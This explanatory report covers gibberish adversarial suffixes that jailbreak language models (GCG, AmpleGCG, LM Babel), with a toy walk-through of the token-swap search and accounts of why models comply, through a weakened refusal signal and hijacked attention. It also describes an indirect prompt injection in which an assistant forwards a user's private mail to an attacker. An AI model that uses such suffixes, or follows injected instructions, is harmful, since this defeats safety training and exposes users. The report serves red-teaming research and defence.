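# Unintelligible adversarial prompts and the limits of red teaming with readable attacks

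## What are unintelligible adversarial prompts, and what is red teaming meant to show?

An unintelligible adversarial prompt is text that means nothing to a person but makes a language model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Such text usually comes from an automated search, and no tester would write it. Most red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail before others do, relies on prompts in ordinary language, so a model can withstand thousands of these prompts and still fail on an unintelligible one.

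A request for instructions on breaking into a neighbour's house could take three forms. In the plain form, the user asks directly, and a typical chatbot declines. In the role-play form, the user asks the chatbot to play a retired burglar in a film who is explaining his craft to an apprentice. Stories like this have worked on some models, but anyone who reads the prompt can see what the writer wants. The unintelligible form repeats the plain request word for word, then adds a line or so of word fragments, an unclosed bracket, a misplaced capital letter and a scrap of what might be computer code. A reader would take the addition for a copying error, but a vulnerable model given this prompt answers the request.

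### Tokens, refusals and access

A language model can process an unintelligible prompt because any sequence of tokens is a valid input. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the text into tokens, and the model turns each one into a list of numbers, then uses these lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 different sequences of just ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and people have written only a tiny fraction of them.

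A model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answer is better, until it declines certain requests with a stock apology. The knowledge remains in the model after this training. The computer scientist Sameer Singh said in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that developers are "just changing the way it expresses things".

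A jailbreak is an input that gets a user an answer the model would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who regularly asks an assistant to summarise unread email. An attacker who knows this sends the user a message containing an instruction, and the assistant follows it and forwards the user's private mail to the attacker. The instruction need not be offensive or dangerous in itself, so a model with flawless refusals could still follow it. (The paper calls this indirect prompt injection and classes jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. To avoid confusion, this report uses "prompt injection" only for the hidden instruction.) A meaningless string can be used for either a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

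How an attacker finds such a string depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's replies. Some attackers have access between these two, for instance when a company's interface also reveals the probabilities of output tokens. Keeping the weights secret may not protect a model, because attacks often transfer, meaning that a string found on one model works on another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that this makes openly released models a practical route to attacking closed ones.

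### From classifiers to chatbots

The idea came from image recognition. In 2013, researchers found that they could make a classifier misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. This was hard to do with text for a while, because one word can't be changed gradually into another the way a pixel can be made slightly redder.

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way round this for classifiers that read text character by character. They used the gradient to estimate which single character swap would most mislead the classifier, then searched for effective combinations of swaps. In one news report, changing a single letter in the word "mood" moved the classifier's answer from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Their search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when they required it to be 90% confident in its wrong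 answer. The changes had little effect on people, and the median accuracy of crowdworkers who sorted the same kind of articles fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

A HotFlip edit is tailored to one text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for strings, called triggers, that would work on any text. They minimised the model's average loss over a whole dataset rather than its loss on a single example, using gradients to replace the trigger's tokens one after another. Three unrelated words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On a task where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, triggers of a single ordinary English word cut accuracy on the "follows" cases from 89.94% to 0.55%. They also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI,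 with a garbled prefix that set off racist output whatever the user had written. They found the prefix using the smallest version of GPT-2, and it also worked on a larger one. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a later method, by Song and colleagues, that generates natural English phrases rather than garbled ones to confuse a classifier.

GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome. Automated search did poorly at first against chatbots that did, and most working jailbreaks were written by hand. That changed in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. On Vicuna, a small open model, GCG produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. When pasted into commercial chatbots,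 suffixes found on small open models succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Developers soon blocked the published suffixes, but most later work of this kind builds on GCG.

### Perplexity

Text like this looks odd to people, and it usually looks odd to language models as well. Perplexity puts a number on the second kind of oddness. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

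PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model reads "The kettle is hot" as four tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| kettle | 1/512 | 6.24 |
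| is | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| hot | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The right-hand column adds up to 11.09, so its average is 2.77, and the perplexity is exp(2.77), or 16. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at every step. If "hot" is replaced with an out-of-place token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 262,144, the average rises to 5.55 and the perplexity to 256, which is 16 times as high. In a long and otherwise normal prompt, the same token would raise the perplexity less because the average would include many more ordinary tokens.

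Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. It changes with the tokeniser and with how much preceding text the model is given. In Hugging Face's demonstration, GPT-2's perplexity on the same Wikipedia articles is 19.44 when they are split into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlap. Perplexity also doesn't track meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd", so an extra letter that leaves the sentence understandable raises perplexity much more than reversing its meaning does.

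Being gibberish, having high perplexity and being found by a search over tokens are separate properties, although the 2023 suffixes had all three. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, observe that a search with no constraint on fluency typically ends in gibberish, which has high perplexity because it is neither fluent nor grammatical. HotFlip's edits came from an optimiser, but people read the text without noticing them. The misspelt film review has high perplexity but is perfectly clear. The suffixes in *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) are nonsense with lower perplexity than GCG's, and in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) an adapted search brought the perplexity of attacks well below that of natural prompts. A request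 in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, looks like noise, but anyone can produce one by following a fixed rule, without any search. A perplexity filter measures only how unpredictable a text is, regardless of where it came from or whether a person could read it.

### Three ways to red team

The oldest approach is to have people write the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack from 0 to 4. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so even a large red team may mostly reflect the ideas of a few people. The exercise also revealed differences between types of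 model. Those trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend.

Writing attacks by hand is expensive, so *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write them. The model generated questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke more of these replies, its best version succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The questions stayed fluent because the model writing them had learned from human text.

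A search over tokens does not require the prompt to be readable. The program starts from an arbitrary string, tries replacing tokens, measures how each replacement shifts the target model's response, keeps the best and repeats. GCG works this way. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes all automated red teaming as search, with a space of candidates, a goal and a way of moving from one candidate to the next. By that description, Perez and colleagues were also searching, but among questions that a fluent model might ask, while GCG searches among all strings of tokens.

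### What a clean result supports

Red teamers usually summarise their work as an attack success rate, which in its basic form is the share of test queries on which the model complied. This rate can vary widely depending on what counts as compliance. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common automated evaluators on 1,040 replies from two Llama models to GCG attacks. The rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator, the paper's first author, put them at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Whether the older model looked more vulnerable than the newer one depended on the evaluator.

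An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a rival method scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The rival's score came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got only one reply, so the two scores measured different things. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that nonsense suffixes produce more of the confused replies that automated judges mistake for successes, which would inflate the success rates of attacks that use them.

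Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts, drawn independently from some population, and finds no failures. The failure rate in that population is then below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This bound can help the developer decide whether to release the model or give it access to more tools, but it holds only for the population the prompts came from. Perez and colleagues likewise describe a run without failures as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". A suffix from a token search has practically no chance of appearing among prompts that people or fluent models write, so even 10,000 clean results provide practically no evidence about whether such suffixes work. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and they need only one string that works. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

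The word "gap" is used for two different problems that a developer in this position may have. A testing gap consists of failures that nobody looked for, and a protection gap consists of attacks that nothing stops. Either can exist without the other. A company that never tries an optimised suffix, but whose input filter happens to block every one of them, has only a testing gap. A company that runs GCG on its model every week, watches it succeed and has no remedy has only a protection gap. The two gaps need different remedies, because more testing shows how the model fails but doesn't stop attackers, while a filter can stop an attack without showing how the model would have responded to it.

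## How are these prompts found, and why do models respond to them?

GCG, the most influential search method, swaps tokens in a prompt and keeps the swaps that make a chosen reply more likely. The procedure is public and fairly simple, but researchers still disagree about why models respond to the strings it produces.

### What the search minimises

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening sentence of a compliant reply, in which the model agrees and restates the request. Once a reply has begun with agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. They did not target the harmful answer itself because a request usually has many possible answers, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many requests. A single agreeing word would have been a poor target, since a suffix that changed the subject to telling a joke would produce one too.

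GCG scores each candidate suffix by the negative log probability of the chosen opening. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, calls this the token-forcing loss:

L(s) = −log p(y | r, s) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | r, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here r is the request, s is the suffix and y is the chosen opening, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is 6.9 if the opening has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.69 if the probability is 1 in 2. The formula resembles the one for perplexity, but it applies to the reply rather than the prompt. It doesn't include the suffix's own perplexity, so a fluent suffix and a meaningless one get the same loss if they make the opening equally likely.

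### Searching through text

An attacker can't change a token gradually, as they could a pixel, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and a closing bracket. The model represents each token as a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, and Zou and colleagues found it relatively trivial to build attacks by adjusting those numbers directly. But the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, so they can't be entered into a public chatbot, which accepts only text.

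GCG gets round this by using the gradient to estimate how swapping a token would change the loss. Each position in the suffix is represented as a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for each of the others. A single gradient calculation over these numbers ranks every possible swap, about 96,000 of them for a suffix of three tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. The ranking is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the ranking only to draw up a shortlist. It samples swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix to measure the true loss, keeps the best suffix and repeats the process.

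An earlier method called AutoPrompt worked almost the same way, but it picked one position in advance and tried replacements only there, while GCG considers every position at once. This change made a large difference on the hardest test Zou and colleagues ran, which was to make a model output a given harmful string word for word. AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of strings on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. GCG succeeded for 88% and 57% with the same number of model runs per step.

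To find a suffix that works on many requests, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests and searches for one suffix that lowers the total. Including losses from several models in the total makes the suffix more likely to transfer to other models.

### A toy search

Suppose an attacker wants a three-token suffix for the request about breaking into a neighbour's house. The starting suffix, "lamp lamp lamp", has a loss of 9.0, so the probability of the agreeing opening is about 1 in 8,100. The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist three swaps, then tests each one. All the numbers are invented.

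| Suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|
| lamp lamp Tues | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| lamp ]; lamp | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| please lamp lamp | 7.9 | 8.4 |

The gradient ranked "Tues" first, but it barely helps when tested. "Please" is the only swap a person might have thought of, and it helps slightly. The search keeps "];" because it gives the lowest loss of the swaps tested, 6.5. In the second round, changing the last token to "ovich" lowers the loss to 3.4. In the third, "Tues" does help when placed in the first position, and the loss falls to 1.2. The suffix is now "Tues ]; ovich", and the opening has a probability of about 30%.

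GCG selects suffixes by their loss, regardless of whether they make sense. It would keep "please answer fully" if that suffix came up and had a low enough loss. But readable suffixes rarely come up, because nearly all token sequences are gibberish. GCG also tests each token swap separately, while a phrase tends to make sense only once all its words are in place. Some later attacks add a fluency term to the loss, which rewards readable text.

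### Other ways to search

An attacker who can't compute gradients can run the same search by changing a token at random and keeping the change if it raises the probability of the agreeing opening. This works on any interface that reveals output probabilities, but it generally takes more attempts because there is no gradient to indicate which of the thousands of possible swaps are worth testing. *Claudini* lists this gradient-free search as one of three branches among GCG's more than 30 descendants. Another branch refines GCG's token swaps. The third treats each position as a blend of many tokens, adjusts the blend smoothly, and gradually sharpens it until one token is left. The agents in *Claudini* produced algorithms that beat all the earlier methods, mostly by recombining parts of them.

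A language model can also learn to write the suffixes. GCG tries many suffixes but returns only the one with the lowest loss. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) first tested all the suffixes GCG had tried, and the success rate on 30 requests to Llama-2 rose from 20% to 77%. On average, more than 12,000 different suffixes worked for each request that succeeded. Some suffixes with very low loss failed because the loss on the first token of the reply was still high. The model began with an apology and then refused, even if the rest of the agreeing sentence would have been likely after a different start. Liao and Sun then trained a language model on pairs of requests and working suffixes. It could write 200 new suffixes in four seconds, and at least one of the 200 worked on Llama-2 for 99 of 100 test requests. Because so many suffixes work, a developer can't solve the problem by blocking the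 known ones.

Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that a model writes more effective gibberish suffixes if it has first learned ordinary language. A suffix writer built from a model already trained on human text succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 74% for one trained from scratch on all the available data. They suggest that the pre-trained model is better at grouping similar requests and matching each group with a type of suffix. They also used about a hundred times as much training data as Liao and Sun and selected it with a stricter judge. With 100 tries per request and two automated judges that both had to agree, their model succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-2, against 81% for Liao and Sun's. On GPT-4, the success rate rose from 6% to 12%, a gain of only three requests out of 50.

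### LM Babel

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied what these strings can do outside jailbreaking. (This is James Zou, not the Andy Zou who led the work on GCG.) They used GCG to search for prompts, which they called LM Babel, that would make a model output a particular sentence. A Babel prompt contains no readable request, so the gibberish alone has to produce the target sentence. The 800 target sentences came in equal numbers from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of harmful strings. A prompt counted as a success only if the model's output contained the exact target.

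| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The search succeeded much more often with short targets than with long ones. For targets of up to ten tokens, its success rate was 91% on the smaller Vicuna and 71% on the smaller Llama-2. For targets of more than 22 tokens, these rates fell below 20% and 10%. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which each token depends increasingly on the reply so far.

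Predictable targets also seemed easier. The two collections with the lowest average perplexity, Wikipedia and the harmful strings, had the highest success rates, although individual sentences showed no clear trend. When the targets were random strings of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. This suggests that a Babel prompt mostly steers a model towards text that was already fairly probable. But the low success rate on random targets may be partly due to the search algorithm. On such targets, the best algorithm in *Claudini* reached about a tenth of the loss of the best earlier method, even though the earlier methods had been extensively tuned.

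Both families of models had been through safety training, yet the harmful strings were the easiest targets. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that the training doesn't extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language. The strings' low perplexity could also explain this, but either way the training didn't visibly make them harder to elicit. On the smaller Llama-2, the tokens of a harmful string had a typical probability of about 8% when a prompt simply asked the model in plain language to repeat the string, compared with about 62% when a Babel prompt was used.

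Babel prompts have some structure. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces such as "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". The prompts had about the same perplexity as random strings, but each token gave slightly more information about the next than in random text. On average, the prompts shared about two tokens with their targets. Sharing more didn't make success significantly more likely, so the prompts weren't working just by containing part of the target text.

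Babel prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation from prompts for Llama-2 broke 97% of them. A person can usually follow a sentence with a word missing, so this fragility counts against the idea that Babel prompts are just noisy sentences. The test was strict, though, because a damaged prompt that led to the same statement in slightly different words would have counted as broken.

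### Do the strings have a hidden meaning?

Some suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues describe one that contained an instruction to restate the first sentence and begin with a word of agreement, which is almost exactly what the loss rewards. They noticed more readable text when they searched over several requests and models at once. They also found suffixes with much less of it, and suspected that the readable one was one of many possible solutions.

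If a string contains an instruction, it should be possible to write that instruction in plain language. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Chaos*, tried to do this automatically. They gave a language model a harmful request with a garbled suffix, told it that the suffix made another model comply, and asked it to explain what the suffix might mean. They then asked it to rewrite the whole prompt as ordinary prose, which lowered the average perplexity from about 2,000 to 14.

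The translated suffixes worked better than the garbled originals on models not used in the search. Across seven commercial models, with at most ten tries per request, the garbled suffixes succeeded 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 61.8% for the translations. Adding a second suffix before translation and rephrasing the request raised the translations' success rate to 81.8%. Li and colleagues argue that other models tend to fail to detect the instruction when it is garbled, but respond to it once it is clear.

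Their best evidence that the original models understood the strings is in the models' replies. One suffix, found using Llama-2, included a fragment about explaining Scotland. The model responded to two unrelated harmful requests by agreeing to help and promising to explain Scotland afterwards. It evidently treated at least that part of the gibberish as an instruction.

The success of the translations is weaker evidence. The translator knew the harmful request and the kind of reply the attacker wanted, so it may have written a new jailbreak. Li and colleagues could have tested this by giving it random strings with the same false assurance that they worked, but their main experiments include no such control. The choice of suffix did matter, since five suffixes from one source gave success rates between 42.5% and 65.5% with the same translator and target model, a spread too large to be chance.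 But different nonsense might also have prompted the translator to invent better or worse jailbreaks.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started with ordinary sentences and searched for a garbled version of each that models would translate back into the original. They then tested whether other models could answer questions about the garbled versions. Many of the sentences described things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory. For comparison, they shuffled the words of the original sentences and mixed in stray punctuation.

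| Text given to the model | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled, with stray punctuation | 54% | 27% |

These are averages over five models that had no role in the search, including GPT-4o. The models recovered a lot from text that few people could read. Duan and colleagues' analysis suggests that the models ignore the irrelevant tokens and work out the sentence from the rest. In one example, a garbled statement about a rising share price still contained the company's name, the word "stock" and the percentage, among scraps of German and computer code.

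Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled instructions paired with normal answers, and these models did about as well in head-to-head comparisons as models trained on the original instructions. This is weaker evidence of understanding, because the models may have learned mostly from the answers. On a set of commonsense questions, one of the models scored 0.604 after training with blank instructions, compared with 0.579 for garbled instructions and 0.530 for normal ones.

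The experiment shows that models can read some gibberish, but not that they can read all of it. Each string in the experiment had a plain-language original because the researchers started with one and searched for strings that would lead back to it. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and measures only its effect on the reply, so a GCG suffix may have no plain-language original.

### The refusal signal

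Another explanation looks inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless)

The result, v, is the refusal direction. Removing it from the activations made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the benefits of yoga.

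Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked whether GCG suffixes work by weakening this signal. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small open models, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests for which they hadn't made it. That came to 990,000 combinations per model. For each one they measured the suffix's push, meaning how far it moved the activations away from refusal:

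push = ⟨a(r), v⟩ − ⟨a(r, s), v⟩

The terms in angle brackets measure how strongly the activations point along v, first for the request alone and then for the request with the suffix. A suffix with a larger push was much more likely to work. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered far less. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds by at most 1.9, and it explained less than 5% of the variation. Ball and colleagues conclude that a suffix's effect on activations is only loosely tied to its linguistic form.

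Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because a model that is about to comply will probably show a weak refusal signal whatever the reason. Changing the push directly is a better test. Ball and colleagues added a reward for it to GCG's loss, and the share of successful combinations on one Llama model rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. Giving the reward too much weight made the attack less successful than it was without the reward. The push therefore seems to contribute to the attack's success but doesn't fully explain it.

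Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, searched for suffixes that minimised the refusal signal in the model's activations, rather than suffixes that made a chosen reply more likely. Suppressing the signal across all layers and tokens worked better than suppressing it at the single most influential point, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on one place in the network. They ran this experiment only on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Larger models resisted the attacks that the researchers could run with their available computing power.

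### Attention

A suffix can influence the reply only if information travels from its tokens to later ones. This happens through attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Chat software places a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that GCG suffixes have their main effect at these markers.

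They took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2, a small model from Google, and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers. Nearly all the attacks failed. They then repeated the test with the agreeing opening already written into the reply, and for most suffixes, more than 60% of attacks still failed. The suffix must therefore do more than make the model start by agreeing, even though GCG's loss rewards nothing else. They also copied the attention output at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones. This alone made most of the failed attacks succeed.

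Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the information arriving at the last marker. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that pressed the model to cooperate. In the later layers, the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. Suffixes that dominated more strongly tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55. The pattern held even among attempts that the model refused, so success alone doesn't explain it.

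Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the markers reduced the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on a Qwen model and 24% on a Llama model. Scores on general benchmarks fell by about two percentage points at most. For GCG suffixes, these tests give the attention explanation stronger causal support than the refusal-signal explanation has, although most of the detailed work used one small model. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that receives little information about a harmful request should be less likely to produce a refusal signal.

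### Does a readable equivalent always exist?

Whether readable red teaming could ever be enough depends on why models respond to unintelligible prompts. If every such prompt had a readable equivalent, testers could in principle find the same weaknesses using ordinary language. Of the explanations above, only hidden meaning predicts that these equivalents exist. If a string works because the model recovers an instruction from it, the same instruction in plain words should usually work too.

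The refusal signal and attention explanations make no such prediction. Readable text can affect both the refusal signal and attention. People have written jailbreaks that work, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that starting GCG from a handwritten jailbreak gave the search a head start in capturing attention. But neither explanation guarantees that some readable sentence will affect the model as strongly as a given string of tokens, and the handwritten prompts that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured had a clearly weaker effect.

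Kumar and colleagues also suggest that models respond to these prompts because safety training concentrates on natural language and covers little gibberish. If so, a readable equivalent will often fail, because it is closer to what the model has learned to refuse.

Each of these explanations may be right about different strings, or about different parts of the same string. The Scotland suffix contained at least one instruction that the model followed, while most Babel prompts stopped working after a change that would hardly affect the meaning of a sentence. This is evidence that some unintelligible prompts have readable equivalents, but not that all do. It would be hard to prove that a particular string has none, because a failed search might only mean that nobody had tried the right words.

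A readable prompt that gets the same answer as an unintelligible one may work through a different mechanism, so training the model to refuse the readable prompt could leave the unintelligible one working. Li and colleagues produced readable versions by translating garbled suffixes that a token search had already found, so a red team would have to run such a search before it could do the same.

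## Why does red teaming with readable prompts miss them?

Red teaming with readable prompts misses unintelligible ones because people and fluent language models almost never write them. If such a test finds no failures, that is little evidence about how the model handles inputs the test almost never produces.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a red-teaming method produces an unintelligible prompt with probability q. If the model fails on a share f_u of those prompts and a share f_r of the readable ones, its overall failure rate is:

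f = q · f_u + (1 − q) · f_r

Suppose a developer runs 500,000 tests and finds no failures. The chance of this is (1 − f)^500,000, which drops to 5% when f is about 6 in a million, so the developer can be 95% confident that f is lower than that. But if q is tiny, the tests put no useful limit on f_u. With q at one in a billion, f could stay below 6 in a million even if every unintelligible prompt caused a failure.

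Adding random gibberish to the test would raise q but wouldn't help much, because a model could withstand thousands of random strings and still fail on the first optimised one.

OpenAI attaches a condition of this kind to one of its figures. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. OpenAI bases the estimate on "the observed distribution of conversations" with an earlier model, so it applies to people who use the new model much as others used the old one and has little bearing on someone who pastes in optimised strings.

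The safety organisation FAR.AI makes an equally narrow claim about its security tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran".

### An exclusion by design

Perez and colleagues deliberately excluded unintelligible prompts from their 2022 study, which used one language model to red team another. They wanted to find failures that users might encounter, so they sought test cases in "well-formed natural language" rather than the "nonsensical character sequences" that gradient-based searches, such as the 2019 work on universal triggers, can find. GCG was still more than a year away, so the exclusion probably seemed unimportant.

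The questions came from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters from DeepMind. Perez and colleagues gave it the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote the next item. At each step, they let it choose only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. After "What is your favourite", for example, a model might give these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Can the generator choose it? |
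|---|---|---|
| colour | 40% | Yes |
| food | 25% | Yes |
| film | 20% | Yes |
| book | 10% | Yes |
| All other tokens together | 5% | No |

A closing bracket is now impossible rather than just unlikely, and so is every string that has a closing bracket at that point. Some gibberish is still possible, because when the model's probability is spread over many tokens, the top 95% can include thousands of them. But a typical GCG suffix has an unlikely token at most positions, and excluding just one of them rules out the whole string.

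Perez and colleagues also cut off each question after its first question mark. Even if Gopher had written an adversarial suffix after a question, this step would have removed it before the test.

### The penalty for drifting from ordinary text

For their most aggressive question writer, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. A classifier estimated the probability r that the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the reward was −log(1 − r). This comes to 2.3 if the classifier is 90% sure and 6.9 if it is 99.9% sure. To stop the writer from repeating one successful question for ever, they subtracted a penalty for drifting from the probabilities it had started with. Leaving aside the details of the learning algorithm, the writer was maximising:

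score = (1 − α) · reward − α · drift

They tried values of α from 0.3 to 0.4. Suppose the writer switches to producing one particular 20-token string every time, and that at the start it gave each of those tokens a probability of about 1 in 30,000, roughly what a token would get in a random draw from a vocabulary of that size. The drift is then about 10.3 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of the negative log probabilities in the kettle example, where the whole sentence came to 11.)

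If the penalty adds up over the tokens, the drift is 206 nats, which subtracts 62 points from the score at the lowest α. The reward would have to reach 88 to match the score of an unchanged writer with zero reward. To produce that reward, the classifier would have to give a harmless reply a probability of about 1 in 10^38.

Summing the penalty over tokens is an assumption, because the paper does not specify whether it is summed or averaged. If it is averaged, the penalty for the drift is only 3.1 points, and the string's reward outweighs it once the classifier is about 98.8% sure that the reply is offensive. The penalty alone may therefore not have ruled out gibberish.

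The writer's training method is a harder obstacle to overcome. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model has already produced. The probability that the original writer produces this 20-token string is exp(−206), or about 3 in 10^90, so it would never have been rewarded for it. GCG doesn't have this problem because it uses gradients to find token swaps, including ones that no fluent writer would try.

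### One string or any string

Because more than one string can work, the chance of drawing a working string is higher than the chance of drawing one particular string. Liao and Sun found about 12,000 suffixes for an average successful request. If each had a probability of 3 in 10^90, their combined probability would still be only about 4 in 10^86. But Liao and Sun counted only the suffixes that their search passed through, and nobody knows how many of the roughly 3 × 10^89 possible 20-token strings work.

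Considering all unlikely strings together avoids this problem. Suppose a tester drops the 95% rule and lets the model choose any token. At each step, the tokens that the rule would have excluded share at most 5% of the probability, so the chance that all 20 tokens come from this group is at most 0.05^20, or about 1 in 10^26. The chance that at least half of them do is at most about 1 in 90 million. A very large test might include one or two strings of this second kind, though most such strings would probably do nothing. With the 95% rule in force, both chances are zero.

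A model that has learned to write adversarial suffixes can easily produce ones that work. For each request to Llama-2, Kumar and colleagues drew 100 samples from such a model and got about seven different working suffixes. Whether testing finds these suffixes therefore depends much more on who or what writes the tests than on how rare working suffixes are among all possible strings.

People are no more likely to write these strings than fluent models are. GPT-4o offers a rough check on this, because OpenAI had more than 100 experts red team it in various languages before its release. Kumar and colleagues then tried suffixes they had produced with open models. With 200 tries per request, at least one suffix worked for 9 of 50 requests on GPT-4o and 12 of 50 on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The coverage argument predicts this result, but it doesn't prove the experts missed the problem. OpenAI could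 have known about it but had no good remedy.

### GPT-Red

Automated red teaming has become far more powerful since 2022. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models so that OpenAI can find and fix their weaknesses. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained it. (Eric Wallace, the first author, also led the 2019 work on universal triggers.)

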